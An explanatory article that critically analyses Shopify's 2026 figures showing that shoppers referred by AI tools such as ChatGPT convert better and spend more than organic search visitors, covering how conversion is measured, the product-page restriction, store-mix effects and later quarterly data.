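# Shopify's finding that shoppers sent by AI tools convert nearly 50% better than search visitors

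## What Shopify reported, and the terms needed to read it

Shopify is a Canadian company whose software runs online stores for other businesses. In May 2026 it reported that people who reached those stores from AI tools such as ChatGPT bought at a rate nearly 50% higher than people who came from organic search, the unpaid results in a search engine such as Google. Orders from the AI-referred shoppers were also 14% larger on average. The data cover January to March 2026, and the comparison of purchase rates includes only visits that began on a product page, which shows a single product.

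Kyle Risley published the figures on 11 May 2026 in *AI-referred shoppers convert better and spend more*, a post on Shopify's enterprise blog for large retailers. The post draws on work by Risley's team, which analyses traffic and purchases across the stores on the platform.

Shopify had already disclosed part of this on an earnings call on 5 May, when its president, Harley Finkelstein, told investors that AI-driven traffic to Shopify stores had grown eightfold in a year and orders from AI searches nearly thirteenfold. Finkelstein also said that this traffic led to purchases more often than traffic from other channels, according to the trade publication Digital Commerce 360. Risley's post added the size of the difference. The e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks had reported the figure by 13 May, in *Shopify data shows AI-referred shoppers convert nearly 50% higher* (2026).

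The finding is often dated to July because PYMNTS, a news site about payments and retail, repeated the figures on 10 July in *Retail’s Best Customer Now Arrives From ChatGPT* (2026). PYMNTS credited them to "a May blog post", and they are Risley's numbers for the first quarter. Shopify has since released second-quarter data, which Search Engine Land covered.

### What Shopify can see, and what it sells

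Shopify gives merchants a storefront, a checkout and a back office for stock and orders, and hosts all of it. At the end of 2025, it had millions of merchants in more than 175 countries, 44% of them in the United States, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. Merchants sold $119.1 billion of goods through the platform in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* (Rijo, 2026).

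Shopify can make a comparison that few others can because all these stores run on one shared system and use the same version of the software. The system logs each visit to a store in the same format. Shopify's *sessions*, a technical reference for merchants who want to query their own data, lists the contents of each record, including the type of page the visitor landed on, the site the visitor came from, and the AI assistant that sent the visitor, if Shopify tracks that assistant by name. The checkout usually runs on the same system, so Shopify also knows whether the visit ended in an order. Shopify can pool this information across stores, while a single merchant has it for only one store, where a month's visits from ChatGPT may be too few to support any conclusion.

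The findings of Risley's team come from Shopify's merchants, not from all of retail. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) found that only 118 of the 2,000 largest online retailers in North America use Shopify.

Shopify also has a commercial interest in this finding. Its income comes from subscriptions and from services whose revenue grows with merchants' sales, mainly payment processing. It earns no special commission on an order that starts in ChatGPT, because merchants with a Shopify store pay the same standard processing rates as on an order that starts in Google. Its stake in AI traffic is less direct. Shopify promotes easy access to AI tools as a reason to use its platform, and that access is more attractive to merchants if they believe AI tools send more valuable visitors.

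Shopify's offer centres on Shopify Catalog, a database of billions of products with descriptions, prices and stock levels, which Shopify supplies to AI companies so that their tools can show accurate listings. It includes eligible products from Shopify stores by default. Merchants choose which AI tools receive their products in Agentic Storefronts, a section of their Shopify account. Shopify (2025) launched this section on 10 December, three weeks before the quarter that Risley analysed. "Agentic commerce" is the industry's term for shopping in which an AI system does some of the work of finding or buying. Shopify's *The agentic commerce platform* (2026) announced the Agentic plan on 11 January, which opens the Catalog to brands whose stores run on other companies' software.

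The Agentic plan has no monthly fee. Shopify earns a card fee when a sale goes through its own checkout. It earns no card fee on sales that begin in ChatGPT, because the shopper pays on the brand's own website through the brand's existing payment processor, according to Shopify's guide to the system. So the plan seems to be at least partly a way to build relationships with brands that aren't customers yet. Shopify also has an advertising business, which lets merchants buy ads in ChatGPT through its ad network, according to eMarketer's *Shopify brings ChatGPT ads into its merchant ecosystem*.

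Risley's post belongs to this sales effort. It links to Shopify's AI products, advises merchants on what to do now, and closes with an appeal to act while "the window is wide open". None of that makes the figures wrong, and Risley included some facts that a pure sales pitch would have dropped, such as that organic search still sends merchants more visits than all the tracked AI tools combined. The bigger risk is in how Shopify chose the figures. It decided which visits to compare and which results to put in the headline, and it did not release the data others would need to try a different comparison.

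### The same desk, bought two ways

An AI referral is a visit to a store that begins with a click on a link in an AI tool. In an example from PYMNTS, someone who lives in a small apartment asks ChatGPT to suggest a well-reviewed standing desk for less than $800. ChatGPT searches for matches, using Shopify Catalog, and shows a few desks. The shopper asks which is the narrowest, then taps the one they choose. The link opens in a browser window over the chat in the phone app, or in a new tab on a computer.

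Either way, the shopper is now in the merchant's own store, usually on the page for that desk. Shopify records the visit, with ChatGPT as the source and a product page as the starting point. When the shopper puts the desk in the cart and pays, the order appears in the merchant's account, labelled as coming from ChatGPT.

Finkelstein demonstrated this process in a LinkedIn video on 24 March 2026, when the current ChatGPT integration was live. OpenAI's help page *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* likewise tells users that they check out on the merchant's store. The first quarter ended a week after the video, so Risley's data mostly cover people who clicked through before this version existed.

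Shopify offers certain merchants a checkout inside the chat in Microsoft Copilot and Google Search's AI Mode. A shopper who uses it never visits the storefront, so there is no visit to compare with a visit from search.

Now suppose the same person starts with Google. They search for "standing desk small apartment", click an unpaid result and land on a store's office furniture page. They look at two desks, leave, read a review, run another search and open a rival store. Four days later they remember the first store, type its address into the browser and buy the desk. Shopify records the first visit as a search visit without a purchase. The second visit produced the order, and Shopify labels it "direct" because the shopper entered the store's address themselves. Search gets no credit in a count of visits that ended in a sale, although the shopper found the store through it.

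Risley similarly describes the typical search journey as three to five searches, then eight to twelve pages across several sites, then a purchase in a separate visit days later, but cites no data for those numbers. With an AI tool, Risley says, shoppers can do all their searching and comparing in one conversation before visiting any store. Shopify calls this journey compression, and it is Risley's explanation for the higher purchase rate.

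### Sessions, conversion and order value

The unit in all these figures is the session, which is one continuous visit to a store. According to Shopify's *Analytics*, a help page for merchants, a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Someone who leaves and comes back two hours later counts as one visitor but two sessions. Every session also ends at midnight Coordinated Universal Time, which is 7 p.m. in New York in January, so a New Yorker who opens a product page at 6:50 p.m. and pays at 7:10 counts as two sessions.

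The conversion rate is the share of sessions that end in a purchase:

conversion rate = sessions with a completed purchase ÷ all sessions

Because the denominator counts visits rather than people, the rate depends on how often people come back before they buy. Suppose 100 people reach a store through AI tools and 100 through search, and three people in each group buy a desk. The AI group visits once each, so its conversion rate is three purchases in 100 visits, or 3%. Some people in the search group return before deciding, so that group makes 150 visits, all through search, and its rate is 2%. The AI group's conversion rate is 50% higher even though the same number of people bought in each group.

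Risley gave no figures per person, so it is impossible to tell whether anything like this happened in Shopify's data. AI users can also leave and come back. But if journey compression is real, they do so less often, and some of the gap in conversion rates would reflect fewer visits per buyer rather than more buyers.

Average order value is revenue divided by the number of orders. In its standard reports, Shopify leaves out taxes, shipping and discounts and does not reduce the figure for returns. If Risley's team used the same definition, the 14% measures what people ordered, before any returns.

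Revenue per session, the average amount a store takes per visit, is the conversion rate multiplied by the average order value. The table uses round organic search figures for an invented store, and the AI column applies Shopify's two gaps to them, with "nearly 50%" rounded up to 50%.

| | Organic search | AI referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Orders | 20 | 30 |
| Conversion rate | 2% | 3% |
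| Average order value | $100 | $114 |
| Revenue | $2,000 | $3,420 |
| Revenue per session | $2.00 | $3.42 |

The two gaps multiply (1.5 × 1.14 = 1.71), so in this store a visit from an AI tool brings in 71% more revenue than a visit from search.

The table also shows that "50% higher" is a relative difference, because 3% is one and a half times 2%. The absolute difference is one percentage point, or ten more orders for every thousand visits. In this example, 97 out of 100 visits from AI tools still end without a sale.

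Shopify did not publish the conversion rates for AI referrals or for organic search. Rates of 0.4% for search and 0.6% for AI referrals would fit its claim, and so would 4% and 6%. The difference would be two extra orders per thousand visits in the first case and twenty in the second. Risley said how fast visits and orders from AI tools had grown, but not how many there were. Merchants on Shopify can look up these numbers for their own stores by filtering the platform's reports for visits from AI tools, which is Risley's first piece of advice.

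## The first-quarter figures in detail

Some figures in Shopify's post cover every visit from AI tools or organic search, and others cover only visits that began on a product page. The table lists the two sets separately.

| Measure, January to March 2026 | AI referrals | Organic search | Visits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate | 49% higher | Baseline | Product-page starts only |
| Conversion rate by merchant category | Higher in 23 of 25, by 56% on average in those 23 | Baseline | Product-page starts only |
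| Average order value | 14% higher | Baseline | Product-page starts only |
| Share of sessions that began on a product page | 55% | 20% | All |
| Growth in sessions over a year | More than 8-fold | About 5% | All |
| Growth in orders over a year | Nearly 13-fold | Not published | All |

Risley rounded two of these figures in the text, to "nearly 50%" and "more than half". The exact 49% and 55% appear only in the chart descriptions. The AI column covers clicks from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Grok and similar tools. Clicks from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, count as organic search.

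### Fast growth from an unknown base

Without visit counts, the growth figures give little idea of how large the channel is. An eightfold increase could mean that a store went from 10 AI visits to 80 or from 10,000 to 80,000.

Organic search may have added more visits over the year than AI tools did, even though its visits grew by only 5% while visits from AI tools grew eightfold. Suppose organic search sent 100,000 visits in early 2025 and 105,000 a year later. To add the same 5,000 visits, AI tools would have had to go from about 700 visits to 5,700. So organic search added more visits if AI tools now send fewer than about five for every 100 from organic search.

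The 5% growth in organic search is a same-store figure, meaning it covers only stores present in both years. Risley did not use that term for AI sessions, so part of their growth may come from merchants who joined Shopify in between, though it can't be a large part. The value of goods sold through Shopify rose 34.8% over the same year, Digital Commerce 360 reported. Even if new stores accounted for all of that rise and a matching share of AI visits, AI sessions at existing stores would still have grown about sixfold.

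### The category results

Shopify also split the stores into 25 merchant categories and compared conversion rates within each one. AI referrals had the higher rate in 23. If AI and search visitors were equally likely to buy, AI referrals would lead in at least 23 categories by chance about once in 100,000 tries, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. This calculation treats the categories as independent, which is only roughly true.

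The split also weakens the explanation that the 49% lead arises because AI tools send more of their users to the kinds of store where visitors buy readily. If that fully explained the lead, it would mostly disappear when Shopify compared stores of the same kind, such as furniture or cosmetics stores.

The 56% figure averages only the 23 categories where AI referrals converted better than search visitors, leaving out the other two. If both groups converted at the same rate in those two, the simple average over all 25 would be about 52%. Risley did not name any of the categories, so a shoe merchant cannot tell whether shoes were one of the exceptions.

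Shopify did not break down order value in this way, and the mix of products could affect it a lot. Suppose people buy only phone cases, at $50 an order, and headphones, at $150. If 40% of orders from organic search are for headphones, the average order is $90. If 53% of orders from AI tools are for headphones, the average is $103, which is 14% more, even though both groups spend the same amount per order on each type of product.

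### The product-page restriction

The conversion comparison covers only sessions "that begin on a product detail page". Shopify omits this condition from the post's opening summary ("AI-referred sessions convert at nearly 50% higher rates than organic search") and gives it only further down. It applies the same limit to order value in a note under the results table, and repeats it for conversion in the questions and answers at the end.

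The summary leaves out this restriction, and so did some of the coverage. PYMNTS included it in the text of its July article but not in the page description it supplies to search engines. The Shopifreaks headline in May also omitted it.

The 49% figure covers only sessions that began on a product page, which excludes 80% of sessions from organic search and 45% of those from AI tools.

Comparing only visits that start on a product page is reasonable because it makes AI and search visitors more alike. Search engines send stores many people who may not plan to buy, such as someone who clicks on a store's article about how to clean leather boots. But a merchant who wants to know what a channel is worth has to count all the visits it brings. Shopify did not publish a comparison of all visits or say why it chose the narrower one.

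The restriction also means that AI sessions starting on product pages more often can't explain the 49% difference, because every visit in that comparison, whether from ChatGPT or Google, started on a product page. Yet Shopify gives this as part of its explanation, saying in the questions and answers that it "explains the higher conversion rates and order values". The cause must be something that still differs between the two groups, such as how much research the shoppers had already done (Shopify's journey compression), who they were, or which stores and products they reached.

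### What the lead could be across all visits

The overall conversion rate of a channel depends on how its visits divide between product pages and other pages, and on how well each kind converts:

overall rate = (share starting on product pages × their rate) + (share starting elsewhere × their rate)

Shopify published the shares and the relative gap on product pages, but nothing about visits that started elsewhere. The rates below are invented to show how much the overall result can change depending on those missing numbers.

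Let organic sessions that start on a product page convert at 3%. AI sessions that start there then convert at 4.47%, which is 49% more. Now suppose that all other sessions convert at 1.5%, whatever their source. The overall rates are:

- organic search: (0.20 × 3%) + (0.80 × 1.5%) = 1.80%
- AI referrals: (0.55 × 4.47%) + (0.45 × 1.5%) = 3.13%

In this example, visitors referred by AI tools convert 74% better than search visitors. The gap is larger than 49% because AI tools send a larger share of their visitors to product pages, where visits convert better.

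Suppose instead that organic sessions starting on other pages convert at 4%, and AI sessions starting on other pages convert at 2%:

- organic search: (0.20 × 3%) + (0.80 × 4%) = 3.80%
- AI referrals: (0.55 × 4.47%) + (0.45 × 2%) = 3.36%

Now AI referrals trail by about 12%. Both cases fit everything Shopify reported.

Visits to a home page could convert better than visits to a product page because people who already know a store often search for its name on Google and click through to the home page. Some of them are regular customers reordering, and Shopify counts them as organic search. An AI tool might send someone to a page other than a product page because they asked about the store's returns policy.

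Some old evidence supports this pattern. *Why most product landing pages are broken experiences* (Campbell-Gross, 2022) quotes figures from the e-commerce software company Monetate for the first quarter of 2018, when visitors who landed on product pages converted at 1.5% and those who landed elsewhere converted at 2.9%. These rates cover shoppers from all sources, not only search, so they can't fill the gap in Shopify's data, but they are useful for a test. If organic search converted at Monetate's two rates, and AI referrals converted 49% better on product pages and at the same 2.9% elsewhere, organic search would convert at 2.62% overall and AI referrals at 2.53%. AI referrals would convert about 3% worse overall, despite doing at least as well on every kind of page, because they land more often on product pages, where conversion is lower.

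The shares also vary between groups of stores. Yottaa's *The Death of the Homepage* covers nearly 700 retail websites over the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday in 2025, when 77% of AI sessions began on a product page, against about 60% of sessions from Google. Yottaa sells software that speeds up online stores, and its customers may be quite different from the typical Shopify merchant, as a holiday sales weekend is from a typical week. Still, the gap between AI tools and search was much smaller than the 55% against 20% that Shopify found. With Yottaa's shares, the invented rates that put AI referrals 12% behind would put them about 15% ahead.

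### Revenue per visit and orders per visit

Two results follow from Shopify's figures by simple arithmetic, though Shopify published neither.

With the exact 49% rather than the rounded 50%, revenue per session is about 70% higher for AI-referred visits than for search visits when both begin on a product page (1.49 × 1.14 = 1.70). This assumes that both figures cover only product-page sessions, as stated in the note under Shopify's table. The body of the post gives the 14% without that condition. If the 14% covers all orders, the calculation mixes two groups of shoppers and the 70% is only a rough guide.

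Orders from AI tools grew nearly 13-fold in a year while sessions grew more than 8-fold, so orders per AI session rose roughly 1.6-fold (13 ÷ 8). The true increase is probably a little smaller, because 13 overstates the growth in orders and 8 understates the growth in sessions. If orders grew 12.6-fold and sessions 8.4-fold, for example, the increase would be 1.5-fold.

Orders per session is close to a conversion rate but not identical. According to Shopify's help page on analytics, one shopper can place several orders in a single session. Orders placed inside a chat, without a store visit, could also inflate the ratio, but there can't have been many in the first quarter. Marketing Brew's *Shopify is pushing forward with agents and AI* (2026) quoted Finkelstein as saying in March that only "about a dozen" Shopify merchants were using agentic commerce technology.

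If the 1.6 is roughly right, the AI lead may be quite new. If organic search converted equally well in both years, and AI traffic improved as much on product pages as elsewhere, then AI sessions in early 2025 converted at about 0.93 times the organic rate (1.49 ÷ 1.6), level or slightly behind. Neither assumption is safe. For instance, AI tools may have started linking to product pages more often during the year, which would change the overall ratio even if conversion on those pages stayed the same. The same improvement also did not appear in the next quarter, when AI sessions and AI orders both grew about threefold from a year earlier, according to Shopify's *AI and organic search are doing different jobs* (2026).

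### What Shopify left out

Besides the comparison of all visits, Shopify did not publish:

- the conversion rates themselves
- the number of stores, sessions and orders in the sample
- margins of error
- a comparison that adjusts for the store, the shopper's device, or whether the shopper had bought there before

Littledata's *What is the average ecommerce conversion rate?* reports an average conversion rate of 1.4% for 2,800 Shopify sites in 2023. If organic search converted at that rate, AI referrals converting 49% better would reach about 2.1%, or seven more orders per thousand visits. But Littledata's average covers all traffic and all landing pages, so the rates behind Shopify's comparison could be well above or below it.

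The missing sample sizes matter more for the category figures than for the main result. For a conversion rate of 3%, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.03 percentage points either way with a million AI sessions. With a thousand sessions it would be about one percentage point, so the rate could easily be 2% or 4%. Shopify hosts millions of stores, so the 49% figure probably rests on a large sample, but some of the 25 category figures may not. Search Engine Land noted that Shopify also withheld the number of merchants and transactions behind its second-quarter figures.

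Device is a more serious omission, because people buy more readily on a computer than on a phone. In Littledata's sample, desktop visitors converted at 1.9% and mobile visitors at 1.2%. At those rates, if 70% of AI referrals and 30% of organic visits came from desktops, AI referrals would convert 20% better because of device alone. These shares are invented and rather extreme, so device could plausibly account for part of the 49%, but probably not all of it.

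Adjusting for new and returning customers might widen AI's lead. Returning customers already trust the store and usually need less persuading, so a channel that brings many of them has an advantage. AI tools seem to bring fewer of them than search does. New-buyer orders from AI searches came at nearly twice the rate of organic search in the first quarter, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drove Orders on Shopify Up 13 Times in Q1* (2026). It is unclear whether "rate" means the share of orders that came from new buyers or the number of such orders per visit. Either way, Shopify evidently has the data to run a fairer test by comparing only new customers from each channel.

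### How differences between stores could produce the gap

The missing adjustment for store could matter most, because conversion rates vary so much between stores. Top Growth Marketing's *What is a Good Conversion Rate for Shopify Stores?* cites newer Littledata figures for 426 Shopify stores over the 90 days to 3 October 2026. The median store converted 1.4% of its visits, while the bottom fifth converted less than 0.5% and the top fifth more than 2.7%. Blend Commerce quotes a separate sample from the software company Shogun, which covers 745 Shopify stores from January to June 2026. Its median was 1.74% and its mean 2.61%, a gap that suggests some stores convert far better than the rest.

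With a spread that wide, AI referrals can convert better than search overall without converting better in any single store. For example, Store A might convert 1% of its visits and Store B 3%, regardless of where the visitors come from. If organic search sends most of its visitors to Store A and AI tools send most of theirs to Store B, AI referrals will have the higher overall conversion rate.

| | Organic visits | Organic orders | AI visits | AI orders |
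|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store A (converts 1%) | 700 | 7 | 300 | 3 |
| Store B (converts 3%) | 300 | 9 | 700 | 21 |
| Both stores | 1,000 | 16 | 1,000 | 24 |

Across the two stores combined, AI referrals convert at 2.4% and organic search at 1.6%. This 50% lead is almost exactly what Shopify reported, but it would not appear in either store's own data.

AI tools could well favour stores like Store B. Shopify tells merchants that AI systems choose products partly based on reviews, press coverage and discussions on sites such as Reddit. Stores with good reviews and a strong reputation probably convert better with visitors from anywhere. Search engines also favour reputable stores, so this could help explain the conversion gap only if AI tools favour them more strongly. A chatbot that recommends three desks may send its visitors to fewer stores than a search page with many results, but Shopify's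 figures don't show whether this happens.

AI tools may still send a larger share of their visitors to the best stores within each category, and the category results don't rule this out. For furniture, for example, they compare AI and search visitors across the same group of stores, but don't account for which of those stores each visitor went to. If AI tools send more people to the best stores in every line of business, their visitors would convert better than search visitors in nearly every category, as they did.

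A similar problem affects another first-quarter figure, which Finkelstein gave on the May earnings call. Visits from AI searches that used Shopify Catalog converted at about twice the rate of visits from other AI searches, which relied on information scraped from the web. Digital Commerce 360 reported that Finkelstein presented this as a benefit of accurate prices and stock levels. That may be right, since a shopper who clicks on an $80 lamp and finds that it costs $120 will often leave. But a tool is also more likely to use a product database when someone asks for a lamp to buy than when they ask how bright a reading lamp should be, and the first person would be more likely to buy even if the data were no more accurate.

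Shopify could use its existing records to determine whether differences between stores explain the 49% lead in conversion that AI visitors have over organic search visitors. It could calculate the gap for each store, then average the gaps. A better test would compare visitors who landed on the same product page in the same week, so that the store, product and price were nearly identical for both groups. If the lead stayed close to 49%, differences between stores could not be the cause.

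## Shopify's later figures

In August 2026 Risley published a second post, covering April to June. Shopify reported that AI-referred shoppers who reached a product page converted about 80% better than those from organic search, up from 49% in the first quarter.

| Measure | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI referrals' conversion lead, product pages | 49% | About 80% |
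| Share of AI sessions starting on a product page | 55% | Half |
| Growth in AI sessions over a year | More than 8-fold | About 3-fold (197%) |
| Growth in AI orders over a year | Nearly 13-fold | About 3-fold |
| Growth in organic search sessions over a year | About 5% | 12% |

The "half" figure comes from Finkelstein, who told investors on the second-quarter earnings call that it was 2.5 times the rate for traditional search, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Credits AI for 34% Revenue Growth in Q2 2026*. That implies a rate of 20% for search, the same as in the first quarter.

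For the main comparison, the May post counted sessions that "begin on" a product page, while the August post refers to shoppers who "reached" one. Read literally, "reached" includes shoppers who landed on a store's home page and clicked through to a product. Risley probably meant the same thing both times, since the August post presents its results as a continuation of the earlier ones. If not, the 49% and the 80% measure different groups of visits.

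Organic search also grew faster than before, at 12% compared with 5%. That surprised Shopify's chief technology officer, Mikhail Parakhin, who wrote on X that "everyone (myself included)" had assumed AI was replacing search, Search Engine Land reported. Part of the difference may come from a change in which stores Shopify counted. The 5% covered only stores present in both years, while the 12% may include stores that joined during the year.

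### Goods people compare and goods people browse

The August post separates what Shopify calls spec-led categories, where shoppers compare specifications, compatibility and reviews before they buy, from taste-led categories, where they already have a brand, product or style in mind and prefer to browse for themselves. In the spec-led categories, AI referrals converted at about twice the rate of organic search.

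Finkelstein gave investors the example of a parent who needs a child's car seat that fits in a sedan. Digital Commerce 360 reported that a search engine might match the words "car seat", while an AI assistant can consider the seat's dimensions and the type of vehicle together. The parent who clicks through from the assistant therefore has less left to check.

The lead is probably smaller outside spec-led goods, since it is 80% overall and about 100% in those goods. If AI and organic visits were spread across categories in the same way, and spec-led goods made up half of organic orders, the lead in the remaining categories would be about 60%.

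The larger lead in spec-led goods fits Shopify's account of journey compression, but AI users may be no more likely to end up buying. If someone choosing a monitor opens product pages at five Shopify stores from Google and buys from one, Shopify records five sessions and one order. If someone else has ChatGPT compare the same five monitors and opens only the page for the one they buy, Shopify records one session and one order. The AI conversion rate is then five times as high, even though both people bought a monitor. This effect should be strongest for goods that people compare carefully and weak for those they buy on sight, such as a T-shirt.

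For taste-led goods, Shopify emphasised new customers instead, and reported that AI tools brought them in at about 1.3 times the organic rate. That is well below the "nearly twice" it reported for new-buyer orders across all categories in the first quarter. If both figures measure the same thing, and the overall ratio didn't fall much in the second quarter, AI's advantage in finding new customers also comes mostly from goods that people research.

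The split tests the idea that AI helps most with research only if Shopify decided which categories were spec-led before looking at conversion rates. If it instead picked out the categories with the largest leads and then named what they had in common, the doubling was partly a result of that selection.

### The Shopify Catalog comparison

According to the August post, shoppers referred by an AI tool converted twice as well when the tool used product data from Shopify Catalog as when it used "scraped or third-party feeds". Finkelstein had made nearly the same claim in May.

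In scraping, a program extracts product details from a store's web pages. A third-party feed is a product list that another company supplies. Data from either source can be out of date or incomplete. With the Catalog, the AI tool queries Shopify's own database instead. According to Digital Commerce 360, the tool can make several queries for one request, so it can check a product's size, price and stock before recommending it.

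Accurate data probably helps, but the doubling could also come from differences between the two groups of visits.

The stores may overlap a lot. Shopify includes eligible products in the Catalog by default, so the same store can receive Catalog visits from one AI tool and visits based on scraped data from another. That overlap would make the choice of tool a bigger concern. If people shop with the tools connected to the Catalog and use the others mainly for general research, Catalog visits would convert better regardless of the data used.

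The products may differ too. A tool that searches the Catalog is likely to pick a product with a full description, and merchants who write full descriptions probably run better stores in other ways, so their visitors would convert well from any source.

The landing page could matter as much as either. Catalog data describes individual products, so a link based on it will usually open a product page, while a tool that has scraped a store might link to a buying guide or the home page. Shopify did not limit this claim to visits that reached a product page. Suppose AI visits convert at 4% on product pages and 1% elsewhere, whether or not the tool used Catalog data. If all Catalog visits land on product pages and only a third of the others do, Catalog visits convert at 4% and the others at 2%.

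Shopify could settle whether the Catalog caused the doubling by having an AI company answer a random half of its shopping requests with Catalog data and the other half without it. Both groups would then contain similar shoppers asking for similar products. Without such a test, the doubling is weak evidence for the Catalog, and it is also the result in which Shopify has the most direct interest. The post advertises the Agentic plan just below its summary of the findings.

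### The October release

On 14 October Shopify launched The Entrepreneur Effect, a data hub mostly about how people start and run online businesses. Its AI figures cover April to June. Lagonsin (2026), in *Shopify says AI-referred sessions convert 80% better*, reported the lead over organic search without mentioning product pages. The figure matches the one from August, so it is almost certainly the same result without the restriction to product pages. A merchant who reads only the October coverage would think it covers all visits.

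Lagonsin also reported that AI-referred orders were 14% larger than orders "from other channels". In May, Risley had given the same 14% as a comparison with organic search alone. Other channels include emails to existing customers, paid advertisements and people who type in a store's address, so their average order could easily differ from that of organic search. A new calculation, for a new quarter and against a different baseline, would be unlikely to give the same number. Shopify probably reused the first-quarter figure and someone described it loosely. It shouldn't count as a second measurement unless Shopify says it is one.

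The release also reported that 75% of AI-referred sales came from outside Shopify's 100 most common product categories, which are much narrower than the 25 in the May post. Lagonsin took the figure as a sign that AI tools may be helping specialised merchants. It would support that conclusion only if the share were lower for sales that didn't come from AI referrals.

### The third quarter and Black Friday

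Shopify reported its third-quarter results on 3 November. Finkelstein said that AI traffic had grown 2.6-fold over the year and AI orders 3.3-fold (Ehsan, 2026, *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*). Rijo noted that Shopify said orders had grown from a small base but did not give its size. The share of AI purchases from outside the top 100 categories was almost unchanged, at 74%.

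Over the Black Friday weekend four weeks later, from 27 to 30 November, merchants on Shopify sold $18.1 billion of goods, 24% more than the year before. Visits from AI channels rose 5.8-fold and orders 6.6-fold, according to 东方财富网's *Shopify：2026年黑五网一大促商家销售额181亿美元 同比增长24%* (2026), a Chinese summary of Shopify's regulatory filing. BetaKit's *Shopify records 24 percent increase in Black Friday Cyber Monday sales* (2026) printed these multiples as percentages, giving the rise in visits as 5.8%.

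Dividing the growth in orders by the growth in visits shows how orders per AI visit changed over each year.

| Period in 2026 | AI visits, against a year earlier | AI orders, against a year earlier | Orders per AI visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | More than 8-fold | Nearly 13-fold | About 1.6-fold |
| April to June | 2.97-fold | About 3-fold | About the same |
| July to September | 2.6-fold | 3.3-fold | About 1.3-fold |
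| 27 to 30 November | 5.8-fold | 6.6-fold | About 1.1-fold |

Orders per visit rose again after the flat second quarter. Purchases inside a chat could account for some of the rise. None of these figures compares AI referrals with organic search, so they don't show whether the 80% lead lasted.

The jump in traffic growth from 2.6-fold to 5.8-fold is surprising. AI shopping may have grown sharply in the autumn, or people may use AI tools more than usual when looking for gifts and discounts. Shopify may also have counted AI channels more broadly for the weekend than for the quarter. On Black Friday morning Finkelstein reported a 3.3-fold rise in sales through AI agents, but that figure covered only Shop, Shopify's own shopping app.

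The breakdown by product category gives the August post some support. AI orders were particularly strong in electronics, home and garden, and sporting goods, according to Media Innovation's *ShopifyのBFCM世界売上高が前年比24％増の181億ドル AI経由注文は6.6倍に* (2026). By contrast, Shopify's five best-selling categories overall were books and four kinds of clothing, which people tend to choose by taste.

Shopify also repeated its claim about new buyers, which three outlets reported differently. Media Innovation wrote that new buyers made up about twice as large a share of AI orders as of orders from other online channels. The Chinese summary said the rate of new-buyer orders was nearly twice that of other online channels, which could mean orders per visit. BetaKit wrote that new-buyer orders were growing twice as fast. The first reading is the most natural, but merchants can't safely use the number until Shopify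 defines it.

### A flat year and a growing lead

In the second quarter of 2026, a visit from an AI tool was about as likely to produce an order as it had been a year earlier. Yet on product pages, AI referrals' conversion lead over organic search rose from 49% in the first quarter to 80% in the second. These findings can both be true because they compare the second quarter with different periods.

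That would imply an odd history, though. If organic conversion and the mix of landing pages had stayed the same, the first-quarter figures would put AI referrals roughly level with organic search in early 2025, and the second-quarter figures 80% ahead by that spring. The lead would then have fallen to 49% by early 2026 and returned to 80% three months later.

Some evidence suggests an early jump in orders per visit. With its results in November 2025, Shopify reported that AI orders had grown 11-fold, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify President*. Resultsense's *Shopify Reports 7x AI Traffic Growth, 11x Increase in AI-Driven Orders* (2025) adds that AI traffic had grown sevenfold, so orders per visit had already risen about 1.6-fold. Rounding could also hide a later increase. Order growth of "3x" could be anything from 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold, and at the upper end orders per visit would have risen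 by 18% over the year.

For the lead to grow from 49% to 80%, either AI conversion on product pages rose by 21%, organic conversion fell by 17%, or both happened to a lesser degree.

The mix of landing pages barely changed between the two quarters, so it can't explain the larger lead. A shift over the year could explain why orders per visit stayed flat, but this seems unlikely because AI tools would have had to send a smaller share of visitors to product pages as their shopping features improved. For example, suppose 70% of AI visits started on product pages in spring 2025 and converted at 4%, and 50% did so in spring 2026 and converted at 5%. If all other visits converted at 1.5%, the overall rate would be 3.25% in both years.

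The extra visitors that organic search gained over the year may have been less ready to buy. But even if none of their visits had led to an order, organic search's conversion rate would have fallen by only 11%. That is less than the 17% needed, unless the new visits were concentrated on product pages.

The season could change AI-referred shoppers' lead over search visitors if it affects the two groups differently. This would happen, for example, if shoppers research garden equipment with AI tools and buy most of it in spring. A general change in how readily people buy would affect both groups alike and not change the lead. Shopify has published one lead for winter and one for spring, so it's impossible to separate a seasonal effect from a lasting change.

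**More use of the Catalog** could explain the larger lead. The timing fits, since the current ChatGPT integration went live a week before the second quarter began. The size also fits if Catalog visits convert twice as well as other AI visits on product pages and their share of AI visits there rose from 25% to 50%. The lead would then grow from 49% to 79% without either group converting any better. However, if the Catalog supplied almost no visits in spring 2025, its growth to a 50% share should have raised orders per AI visit by about half over the year, but they stayed flat. Something else, such as AI shopping spreading to people who were only browsing, would have had to cancel out the increase.

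Shopify counts only shoppers sent by the AI tools it tracks. If it added a tool whose users buy more often than those of the tools already tracked, the AI conversion rate would rise even if nobody's behaviour changed.

Shopify's figures don't show how much any of the last four contributed. The most useful missing numbers are the quarterly conversion rates on product pages for AI referrals and organic search, which would show whether AI referrals started converting better or organic search started converting worse. A breakdown by AI tool would show whether a change in the list was responsible.

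## What Adobe and other companies measured

Adobe sells Adobe Analytics, software that retailers use to record what visitors do on their websites. In Adobe's data, AI referrals to US retail sites converted 90% better than other visits in September 2026, as Sugue reported in *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they had converted worse.

### How Adobe's comparison differs from Shopify's

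Adobe draws on more than a trillion visits to US retail sites, covering 100 million products in 18 categories, according to its *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). That total describes the whole dataset, not the number of visits behind any one result. Adobe gave the same total in its first report on the subject, *Traffic to U.S. retail websites from Generative AI sources jumps 1,200 percent* (2025). The company declined to disclose what share of those visits came from AI tools, according to Chief Marketer's *AI Delivers High-Value Shoppers to Retailers, New Data Finds* (2026).

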